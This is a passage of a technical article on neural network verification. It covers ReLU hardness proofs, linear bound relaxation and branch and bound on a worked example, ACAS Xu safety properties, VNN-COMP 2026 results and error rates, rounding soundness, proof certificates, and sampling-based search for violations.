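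A network's inputs can also be fractions, so setting a, b and c to 1/3 would satisfy the clause without making any of them true. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues added the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each variable x, with ε a very small number, and required it to stay between 0 and ε. But the expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so this value is still allowed. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0 would leave only true and false, because between 0 and 1 this expression is 0 only at the two ends.

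Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this half of the proof and found a gap in the other half, which has to show that a short piece of evidence always exists. Katz and colleagues had proposed the violating input itself as the evidence, but had not ruled out that it might take an enormous number of digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-off state of every ReLU. Once those states are fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Their argument also implies that if any violating input exists, there is one of manageable length.

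Verification is hard because of the many combinations of on and off states the ReLUs can take, not because the number of inputs is infinite. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

These results describe the worst case, and trained networks can be far easier to verify. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, but the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property.

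### Bounds in place of exact solutions

Most verifiers that replaced Reluplex start with bounds on the output that are quick to compute, and split the problem only where those bounds are too loose. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors, which can handle many parts of the split problem at once.

The example network is small enough to work through by hand. The property to prove is that the decision is positive whenever x1 is between 0 and 4 and x2 is between 0 and 1. The property holds, but with no margin, because f falls to 0 at (4, 1).

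Interval bounds are the simplest kind. In this region x1 + 6 x2 lies between 0 and 10, so the first ReLU is always on and its result is at most 10. The other sum, x1 − 6 x2, lies between −6 and 4, so the second ReLU's result is at most 4. This gives

f ≥ 1 − 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = −0.4,

which is not enough. As on the full box, the intervals ignore the fact that the two neurons peak at different values of x2.

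A linear relaxation keeps track of x2 by replacing the ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below its graph. Write z for x1 − 6 x2. Between z = −6 and z = 4, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line that joins its two ends, which is 0.4 z + 2.4. (For a range from l to u that includes zero, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l).) Putting this line in place of the second ReLU gives

f ≥ 1 − 0.1 (x1 + 6 x2) − 0.1 (0.4 (x1 − 6 x2) + 2.4) = 0.76 − 0.14 x1 − 0.36 x2.

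The lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.16, at (4, 1). The bound is better because the formula keeps x2, whose effects on the two neurons partly cancel. On the full box, the same method gives −0.96, compared with −1.8 from intervals and a true minimum of −0.6. This proves in one step that f stays above −1, whereas the proof with intervals required splitting the box into four pieces.

CROWN, the method that gave this family its name, repeats the substitution through every layer, from the output back to the inputs, until it has a single linear formula. Sometimes it needs a line below a ReLU rather than above it. If the ReLU's state is uncertain, it can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1. A poor choice of α makes the bound looser but, apart from rounding, never makes it wrong. For example, when x1 is between 4 and 8 and x2 is between −1 and 1, using α = 0 for both neurons gives an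 upper limit on f of 1, while α = 1 gives 0.2, the true maximum. The refinement α-CROWN improves these slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step numerical search.

The property still needs a proof, because −0.16 is below zero. Branch and bound completes it by splitting on the second ReLU, the only one whose state is uncertain:

- If it is on, its result is x1 − 6 x2. The terms in x2 cancel, which leaves f = 1 − 0.2 x1. This is at least 0.2.
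- If it is off, f = 1 − 0.1 x1 − 0.6 x2. This is at least 0.

Every input in the region belongs to one of these cases, so the decision is positive throughout. Replacing x2 with −x2 does not change f, so the proof also covers negative x2, and the decision is positive whenever x1 is at most 4. No amount of splitting could prove this for the altered network, because of its faulty strip near x1 = 3.5.

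A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. Cutting the range of x2 at 2/3 completes the proof here, since the linear relaxation then gives 0 on both parts. If the cut is in the middle, the upper half still gives about −0.06 and needs another cut. Much of the skill in designing a verifier is therefore in choosing the splits. PyRAT, one of the tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, can split the inputs for small problems and splits the neurons for larger ReLU networks.

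The condition that defines each split can also tighten the bounds. If the region extends to x1 = 8, the formula for the case where the second ReLU is off, 1 − 0.1 x1 − 0.6 x2, falls to −0.4 at (8, 1). That point does not belong to the case, because the second ReLU is on there. Wherever the second ReLU is off, x1 − 6 x2 is never positive, so adding 0.1 times it cannot raise the formula. The sum is 1 − 1.2 x2, which is at least −0.2, the true minimum for this case. β-CROWN uses multipliers like this 0.1 to build the split conditions into its bounds.

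### From hours to seconds

The 2026 competition tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. That made 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools settled all of them.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Not settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 2 |
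| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 3 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 3 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 7 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 8 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 9 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 29 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 68 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 94 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 101 |

SobolBox searches for counterexamples by sampling and optimising, so its 115 "proved" answers are well-founded guesses rather than proofs. A few tools lost points for wrong answers or faulty counterexamples, including Agate, which had a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

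The weaker results help show what tighter bounds and input splitting each contribute. SuperSimple uses linear relaxation with optimised slopes but never splits, and it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. Agate splits the inputs but uses only interval bounds, and it proved 85. The three leading tools combine tighter bounds with splitting. The comparison is rough because the tools also differ in hardware and in how well they are tuned.

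Ladner and colleagues number the instances but don't name the properties. The natural order is properties 1 to 4, each on all 45 networks, then properties 5 to 10 on one network each. This order fits the results well because it puts the violations of properties 3 and 4 on exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out of their tests. Assuming this order, properties 5 to 10 compare as follows.

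| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | proved in 5.4 hours | proved in 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | proved in 50 hours | proved in 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | out of time | violated, 1.8 seconds |
| 8 | violated, 11 hours | violated, 1.4 seconds |
| 9 | proved in 28 hours | proved in 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | proved in 5.5 hours | proved in 1.6 seconds |

Some of the gain comes from better hardware. PyRAT ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card, while Reluplex was a proof of concept. But hardware alone is unlikely to explain an improvement of more than 10,000 times on several properties, so much of the gain probably comes from the methods.

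### What each answer is worth

A timeout doesn't show whether a property holds. In 2017, Reluplex timed out on property 1 for four networks and on property 7 for one. Later results show that property 1 holds on all 45 networks and that property 7 fails. An engineer who had read all five timeouts as "probably safe" would have been right about four and wrong about one, and the output would not have shown which one.

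The violation of property 7 means that at least one encounter in the full range of inputs leads to a strong turn despite a large vertical separation. Such encounters could occupy a tiny region or a large one, and finding out which requires a way to count violations.

A violation does not always indicate a fault. The three networks that violate properties 3 and 4 are used for encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least 60 seconds. Repeating "clear of conflict" is sensible there, which is presumably why Katz and colleagues exempted these networks.

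The two sets of results also differ on one network. Reluplex reported violations of property 2 on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. In the competition, the property failed on only 34, and the leading tools proved it for the other two. Rounding error in Reluplex or an error in the published table could explain the difference. Running the network on the input reported as a violation would have shown which result was correct.

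A proof covers every input in its region, including inputs no one would think to test, but it does not apply outside that region or to any other condition. The proof of property 3 does not show what the network advises when the intruder is 1,900 feet away. It also does not show which of the four turns the network chooses, since the property only rules out "clear of conflict".

### Whether the aircraft stay apart

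Even a complete set of such proofs would not show that the system prevents collisions. In the region of property 3, the two aircraft are no more than 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at a combined speed of at least about 1,940 feet per second. They meet in less than a second, and by then a strong turn of 3 degrees per second has moved the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. If both aircraft are at the same height, they may still collide even when the network satisfies the property. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" would also satisfy property 3 at every step, while the ownship flew almost straight ahead.

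The properties describe the network in an open loop, as a function from one input to one advisory. In flight, the network runs in a closed loop, where each advisory changes the aircraft's motion and that motion determines the next input.

Reachability analysis is one way to verify the whole loop. It starts with a set of possible encounters and finds every advisory that the network could give for any of them. It then calculates all the positions that the aircraft could reach by the time of the next advisory, and repeats both steps from those positions. If the set of reachable positions never includes a collision, the system is safe from every starting point in the original set. Verifiers are used to find the possible advisories at each step because they can analyze a whole region. The calculated set is usually somewhat larger than the true one, so it can include collisions that could never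 happen.

Julian and Kochenderfer combined reachability with network verification in this way to verify the safety of two collision-avoidance systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. They modelled these open-source examples on early versions of the ACAS X family, parts of which were not publicly available. Their result shows that closed-loop proofs are possible for networks of this kind, but it does not cover the ACAS Xu networks. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted in 2020 that there was still no proof for the ACAS Xu networks that a collision is impossible from every initial state, and attributed this to the networks' complexity.

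*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) showed that the prototype was unsafe. Its method, backreachability, starts from collisions and traces the motion backwards to find encounters that could have led to them. Bak and Tran also rounded the state of the encounter to fixed steps before passing it to the network, so the network receives only finitely many inputs, and checking them one by one covers every case.

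The rounded system approximates the original, but Bak and Tran's other assumptions favour the network. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory instantly and manoeuvres ideally, and an intruder that only flies straight. Real flights are less forgiving, so these assumptions strengthen a finding that the system is unsafe, though they would weaken a finding that it is safe.

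The same family of networks still fails at its main task despite 139 proofs about its behavior. The objection to open-loop properties is correct, and the people who write them mostly accept it. The properties still help find specific faults, as property 8 did, and closed-loop methods need the same kind of reasoning over regions at every step.

Another approach turns the closed loop into a single open-loop problem. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, one network combines a controller, the equations of motion and a safety certificate. The certificate is a neural network trained to mark out a set of safe states. A verifier checks two conditions over the whole range of states. Every state in the safe set must respect the safety limits, and one step from any state in the set must lead to a state in the set. If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe for any number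 of steps, so there is no need to trace its path. The control tasks have between two and six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 instances, of which six hold and six fail. A failure means the certificate is wrong, but the controller might still be safe.

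## The 2026 verification competition: what can be checked and how often the checkers err

ACAS Xu is one of 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The others include image classifiers, flight controllers, power grids and database software, so together they show more broadly what verifiers can prove or disprove. The organisers run the tools on the same problems, so they can detect some errors when the tools disagree.

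Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances with an average limit of about 141 seconds, and the extended track had 245. The organisers ran all 13 ranked tools on rented machines that cost the same.

In the scoring that Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". It loses 150 points for an incorrect answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Without this rescaling, a single benchmark of sentence classifiers, with 1,080 instances, would make up almost a third of the total.

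### Two tools far ahead of the rest

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Settled | Share of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78.2% |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 60.7% |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 59.0% |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 52.7% |
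| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 49.7% |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 46.2% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46.0% |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 40.9% |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 559 | 16.6% |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 7.5% |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak is also a co-author of the competition report. Vibecheck combines established methods, such as linear bounds with optimised slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its creators think may be new. It gave no incorrect answers and finished ahead of several tools that research groups had been developing for years. Writing a strong verifier apparently no longer takes years, at least for people who know the field and have published methods and public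 benchmarks to work from.

The 2025 competition was smaller. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN won with 2,575 settled instances, followed by NeuralSAT with 2,437. The main track gained eight benchmarks in 2026, so the rise to 3,164 settled instances does not measure progress. The winning approach in both years was linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

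Research teams propose the benchmarks and choose problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, so the 94% figure does not mean that α,β-CROWN could settle 94% of the questions people might ask about neural networks. For three of the image benchmarks, the teams removed images that simple bounds could already handle. They also simplified some networks. The object detector, for example, is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network in place of its main part.

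### What the instances ask

In almost two-thirds of the instances, the task is to check whether a network's answer stays correct throughout a small region around one example. These instances come from nine image benchmarks, with 1,075 instances in total, and from the sentence benchmark. For images, each colour value can usually change by up to a small amount ε, such as 2/255, which is two brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Even these regions contain far too many images to test individually. If each colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph can change by at most two steps, there are about 10^2147 possible images.

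Some regions represent physical changes. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a four-thousandth of a degree.

Other benchmarks test different properties. Networks from Collins Aerospace estimate how long an aircraft component will last, and some of their properties require the estimate to stay within a given range whenever the sensor readings are within their own given ranges. Another group of networks predicts settings for a power grid, and the properties limit how far a prediction may break physical constraints such as a line's capacity. A few benchmarks, such as cersyve, the small set of safety certificates for controllers, cover a whole state space.

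Most of the competition's proofs therefore cover a tiny part of the input space. With ε = 2/255, the box around one CIFAR-10 photograph fills about 10^−5543 of the space of possible images. Most of that space is noise that no camera would record, so there is no point in covering it. But a new photograph will almost certainly also lie outside the boxes around all the test images, and someone would have to run the verifier again to get a guarantee for it.

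### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 36 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 |
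| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| VGGNet16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

Four tools proved most properties of the largest network in the table, which has about 500,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any property of the smallest network.

The region explains much of this. Some VGGNet16 instances allow a single pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change slightly. When the allowed change is small enough, few ReLUs can switch, so a verifier needs few splits. The drone controller's regions are ring-shaped sets of states instead of small boxes around one point.

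The ReluSplitter benchmark uses this effect deliberately. Its program rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs can switch within the region, but the network still computes the same function. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it is true.

The number of inputs also affects how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces. Five tools settled all 32 instances.

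The operations inside the network can matter more than either. The traffic-sign networks round values to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any property of them. α,β-CROWN returned 36 answers, all reporting violations.

### Training networks that are easier to prove

Certified training makes verification part of training. One method, MTL-IBP, penalises a network both for its errors on deliberately altered images and for the worst error that interval bounds allow. This pushes the network towards weights that give tight bounds.

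People judge the result by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change to the image within ε alters the decision. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed a benchmark of such networks for the competition, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
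|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The standard network for ε = 8/255 classifies 57.19% of the images correctly but has a certified accuracy of 35.49%, a gap of 21.7 percentage points. Timeouts account for at most 1.34 points of the gap. For the rest, about a fifth of all test images, the network classifies the original correctly but some alteration within the limit changes its decision. This training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which is well over 90% for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10.

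At ε = 2/255, the timeouts matter more, because they leave it unclear which network is more robust. α,β-CROWN can prove more about the standard network, which has a certified accuracy of 66.04% against 60.28% for the wide one. But if every image that timed out were safe, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using almost 35 days of computing in total. Kaulen picked 60 instances for the competition, including 18 that had timed out and 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck settled 33.

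### Choosing the region

A box around a test image is easy to define, but it's a crude model of how an image can change. It lets each pixel change independently, so it includes noise that no camera would produce, and it leaves out ordinary changes such as a slight rotation. Making the box larger doesn't solve this, because a larger box may include images that should get a different decision, as Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

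Some benchmarks restrict the region to plausible inputs by using a second network, a generator, that turns a few numbers into an image. In one benchmark, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces the view from a car's camera. Another network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. The region is a five-dimensional box, and every point in it corresponds to an image the generator can produce. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 instances.

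A similar benchmark slants handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 of its instances. With this approach, a proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to fog if the generator never learned to produce fog.

MetaRoom defines its input region by the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera moves. This region contains every real view, but also many combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce, so a violation may be an image that could never occur.

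Another approach derives the region from the network's own behaviour. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that runs a network on many examples and records the values of the neurons in one layer, or just whether each is on or off. It then trains a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the network's decision from those records. A path through the tree that leads to only one decision becomes a rule, such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the decision is 2". The region is the set of all inputs that satisfy the rule.

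One rule of this kind for the example network is that the decision is positive if both hidden neurons have values of at most 5. This holds because f is then at least 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The rule covers the triangle in the input space with corners (5, 0), (0, 5/6) and (0, −5/6), a region few people would think to write down.

A rule learned from examples can also be slightly wrong. If no example had neuron values between 5 and 6, the tree might set both limits at 6. The rule would fit every example but fail at (6, 0), where f is −0.2. Gopinath and colleagues report a rule for the digit 2 that matched 917 training images with no exceptions. On new images, its precision was 94.66%, so about one matching image in 19 was an exception.

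Prophecy can pass a rule to Marabou, a successor to the verifier Reluplex. Marabou first checks the rule within a box around the training images that satisfy it. If that fails, Prophecy narrows the check to the neuron values of one image, and finally to that image alone. The last check always succeeds, but it proves no more than running the network once would. Anyone who uses such a proof needs to know which check succeeded.

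### Incorrect answers and their causes

Anyone can detect a false "violated" result by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but detecting a false "proved" result requires finding a real violation, which perhaps no one can do on hard instances.

The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench to expose such errors. The team planted violations in the networks and made them hard for standard searches to find. A tool that returns "proved" for an instance with a planted violation is wrong, whether or not any other tool finds the violation. On the 60 instances in 2026, no tool proved more than 14 properties. α,β-CROWN proved 14, found 45 violations and received a penalty on the remaining instance, its only penalty in the main track. Vibecheck found 39 violations and had no penalties. CORA also proved 14 properties but found no violations. It left the other instances unsolved, as a sound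 verifier should when it cannot find an answer, and had no penalties.

The SAT ReLU benchmark also has known answers. Its proposer, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 logic puzzles with a solution and 50 without, and turned each into a network, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness argument.

Ladner and colleagues count all penalties in one table, combining incorrect answers with missing counterexamples. The results for each benchmark show where the penalties occurred.

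| Tool | Penalties | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentences, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentences, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentences, 2 on malware, 1 on ACAS Xu, 1 on cersyve |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | generated road images |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

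The report explains only Agate's penalties, which came at least partly from the late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT may have had a similar problem. On the sentence benchmark, it found 573 valid counterexamples and received 86 penalties, a total of 659, which is close to the 662 violated instances. This total would fit if NeuralSAT found nearly every violation but sometimes wrote out a faulty counterexample. It would also fit if the penalties were for 86 false proofs, which would be much more serious.

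The 12 tools other than Agate received 180 penalties and gave about 24,100 answers that the organisers accepted. Their known error rate is therefore about 0.7%, which excludes false proofs that no one has refuted. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, for example, ACT got credit for proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed most of the instances with known violations, so a false proof was unlikely to be exposed. On the generated road images, SobolBox got credit for nine proofs, one more than any verifier, although it only samples and optimises.

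### Counterexamples on the borderline

Rounding can make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. In the example network, f is exactly 0 at (4, 1), so the decision there is positive. A rounding error of a billionth could make the output negative and create an apparent violation of a property that holds.

In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth. The tolerance raised SobolBox's count of incorrect answers from 55 to 437, CORA's from 2 to 20 and NNV's from 0 to 19, because accepting more counterexamples meant that more "proved" answers counted as wrong. Some of those proofs may have been correct for the property as written, since a tolerance in effect changes the property.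 Kaulen and colleagues ranked the tools by the results without tolerance.

The 2026 rules check a counterexample's input more strictly than its output. The input must lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of the software. If that output violates the property, the counterexample is valid and refutes any proof by another tool. If it falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample doesn't refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference software also rounds its results.

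### The network on paper and the network in use

Rounding also affects proofs. In floating-point arithmetic, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neuron may add thousands of products, and the order can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the computer handles at once.

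Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, rather than of the network in use. A verifier that allows for its own rounding errors gives correct bounds for the ideal network, but the network in use is a different function, and its output can fall outside those bounds. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on networks they had designed to behave differently under different arithmetic, and every verifier failed at least two of the tests.

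Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not fix this, because it would describe the ideal network more precisely while people would still be using the rounded one. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations. All three must be fixed and known in deployment, but many real systems change the order from run to run. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within a known limit.

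The test networks were built to deceive, so the result is most worrying for someone verifying a network from an untrusted supplier. In a network that no one has tampered with, rounding usually changes the outputs very little. A proof with a comfortable margin should still hold there, but the proof that the example network is positive whenever x1 is at most 4 has no margin.

### Proofs that another program can check

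A verifier can also contain ordinary bugs. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code, and proving that much code correct is rarely practical. In slides on the same work, Duong and colleagues note that verifiers give a counterexample when they answer "violated" but no evidence when they answer "proved".

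Their remedy is to have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that people then need to trust only the checker, which is small enough to verify.

The proof that the example network is positive when x1 is between 0 and 4 and x2 is between 0 and 1 makes a short certificate. The verifier split on the second ReLU, so the certificate lists two cases, "on" and "off". The checker first makes sure that the cases leave nothing out. It then looks for a violation in each one:

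- With the ReLU on, a violation needs 1 − 0.2 x1 < 0, so x1 would have to be above 5. The region allows at most 4.
- With the ReLU off, a violation needs 0.1 x1 + 0.6 x2 > 1. Multiplying x1 ≤ 4 by 0.1 and x2 ≤ 1 by 0.6 and adding the results gives 0.1 x1 + 0.6 x2 ≤ 1, which rules this out.

The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose this ReLU or computed its bounds. A bug in either step can lengthen the certificate or make the check fail, but it can't make a correct checker accept a false proof.

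Duong and colleagues' certificates record only the splits, and their checker passes each remaining case to a standard linear programming solver. An older method, introduced for Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), also records multipliers such as 0.1 and 0.6, so its checker only has to multiply and add. If rounding has made the verifier wrongly report "proved", the check fails and the user gets a warning.

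Duong and colleagues compared the two methods on 400 properties that hold, allowing 1,000 seconds to prove and check each one. NeuralSAT with their checker completed 363, and Marabou with its checker completed 70. The difference was greatest on convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Of the 200 properties for those networks, NeuralSAT and its checker completed 177, and Marabou and its checker completed 1. Part of the gap comes from Marabou being slower at finding proofs, because the comparison measures each verifier together with its checker.

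Duong and colleagues' checker has about 800 lines of code, but it relies on Gurobi, a large commercial solver that uses floating-point arithmetic. They suggest running several solvers to guard against errors in any one of them. The checker also can't yet handle residual networks, which many modern image classifiers use. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a stricter checker for Marabou's certificates, written in Imandra, a programming language that lets people prove that the checker itself is sound.

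Certificates take up a lot of memory, and verifiers must switch off some optimisations to produce them, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that removing unnecessary steps made certificates 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. There is probably a limit to how much certificates can shrink, because if every true property had a short proof, NP would equal a related class called coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

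Certificates would settle whether ACT proved all 200 transformer properties, so it would not matter whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier. They would not resolve Szász and colleagues' objection, because certificate checkers, like the verifiers, analyze the ideal network. The 2026 competition did not require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

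## Estimating how much of a region is wrong

A result of "violated" from a verifier doesn't show how much of the region is wrong. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) points out that one model might have a small unsafe region around its counterexample while another has widespread violations. When a network is too large for any verifier, a related question is how much engineers can conclude from tests that all passed. Random sampling gives a partial answer to both questions.

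### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a property fails on a fraction p of its region, and a tester draws n inputs independently and uniformly at random from that region. The probability that none of them violates the property is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. The tester therefore needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

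In the altered example network, the faulty strip near x1 = 3.5 covers about 3.8% of the region where x1 is at most 4. About 80 random points would probably have exposed it. The tester missed it with thousands of points because every point had a whole-number value of x1.

The same formula also gives an upper limit on p. If n random samples contain no violation, the tester can state with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n, because a larger share would produce n clean samples less than 5% of the time. The limit is 0.3% after a thousand clean samples and two in a million after 1.5 million, but it never reaches zero.

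Small faults become much harder to hit as the number of inputs grows. If a faulty zone spans 1% of the range of each input, then with one input p is 0.01 and 300 samples are enough. With five inputs, as in an ACAS Xu network, p is 10^−10 and the tester needs about 3 × 10^10 samples, which takes more than eight hours at a million evaluations per second. With ten inputs, the same search would take almost ten million years.

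Measuring a large fault is far easier than finding a small one. With a million samples, the observed violation rate is within 0.16 percentage points of the true rate at 99% confidence, no matter how many inputs the network has.

### Rare in the region, common in use

The share p equals a share of volume only if the samples are uniform. Under any other distribution, p is the probability that an input from that distribution violates the property, which can differ widely from the share of volume. If x1 always lies between 3.4 and 3.6 in use, and x2 varies evenly over its range, about 75% of the altered network's inputs fall in the faulty strip. If x1 never enters that range, none do. Uniform sampling gives 3.8% in both cases.

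The distribution is especially hard to know for a network that controls something, because each decision affects the next input. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of networks on two tasks, a simple grid game and robot navigation without a map, and mapped where small changes to the input lead to a bad action. Such inputs could be concentrated in small parts of the input space, where ordinary testing was unlikely to find them, yet a few of them had a major effect on safety. The unsafe regions also moved unpredictably during training, so a map of one version of a network may not fit the next.

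A low violation rate doesn't protect against an attacker either. Attackers don't have to draw inputs at random, and one violation is enough if they can reuse it.

### Searching for violations

The usual search method is projected gradient descent. It starts at a random input, calculates how the output changes with each input variable, and takes a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If a step leaves the region, the search moves back to the nearest point inside. It continues until it finds a violation or runs out of steps, then starts again elsewhere.

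In the altered example network, f falls as x1 grows over most of the region. A search that starts at (1, 0) and moves 0.05 at a time takes 49 steps to reach x1 = 3.45, where f is −0.19. A search that starts at (3.8, 0) also moves right, but it stops at the edge of the region, (4, 0), where f is 0.2, and misses the strip to the left of its starting point. This is why these searches use many starting points.

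SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, runs this kind of search before it attempts a proof. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 85% as many violations as the winner, α,β-CROWN. It found all 662 violations on the sentence classifiers but none of the planted ones on SoundnessBench.

Other falsifiers combine sampling with optimisation. The tool in *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) draws 20 samples per input variable, or 100 for an ACAS Xu network. It uses Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each variable's range into as many equal parts as there are samples and puts one sample in each part. An optimiser then searches near the most promising samples for lower and higher outputs. The tool treats the lowest and highest outputs found as the limits of the network's full output range. If nothing in that range could violate the property, it reports that the property holds.

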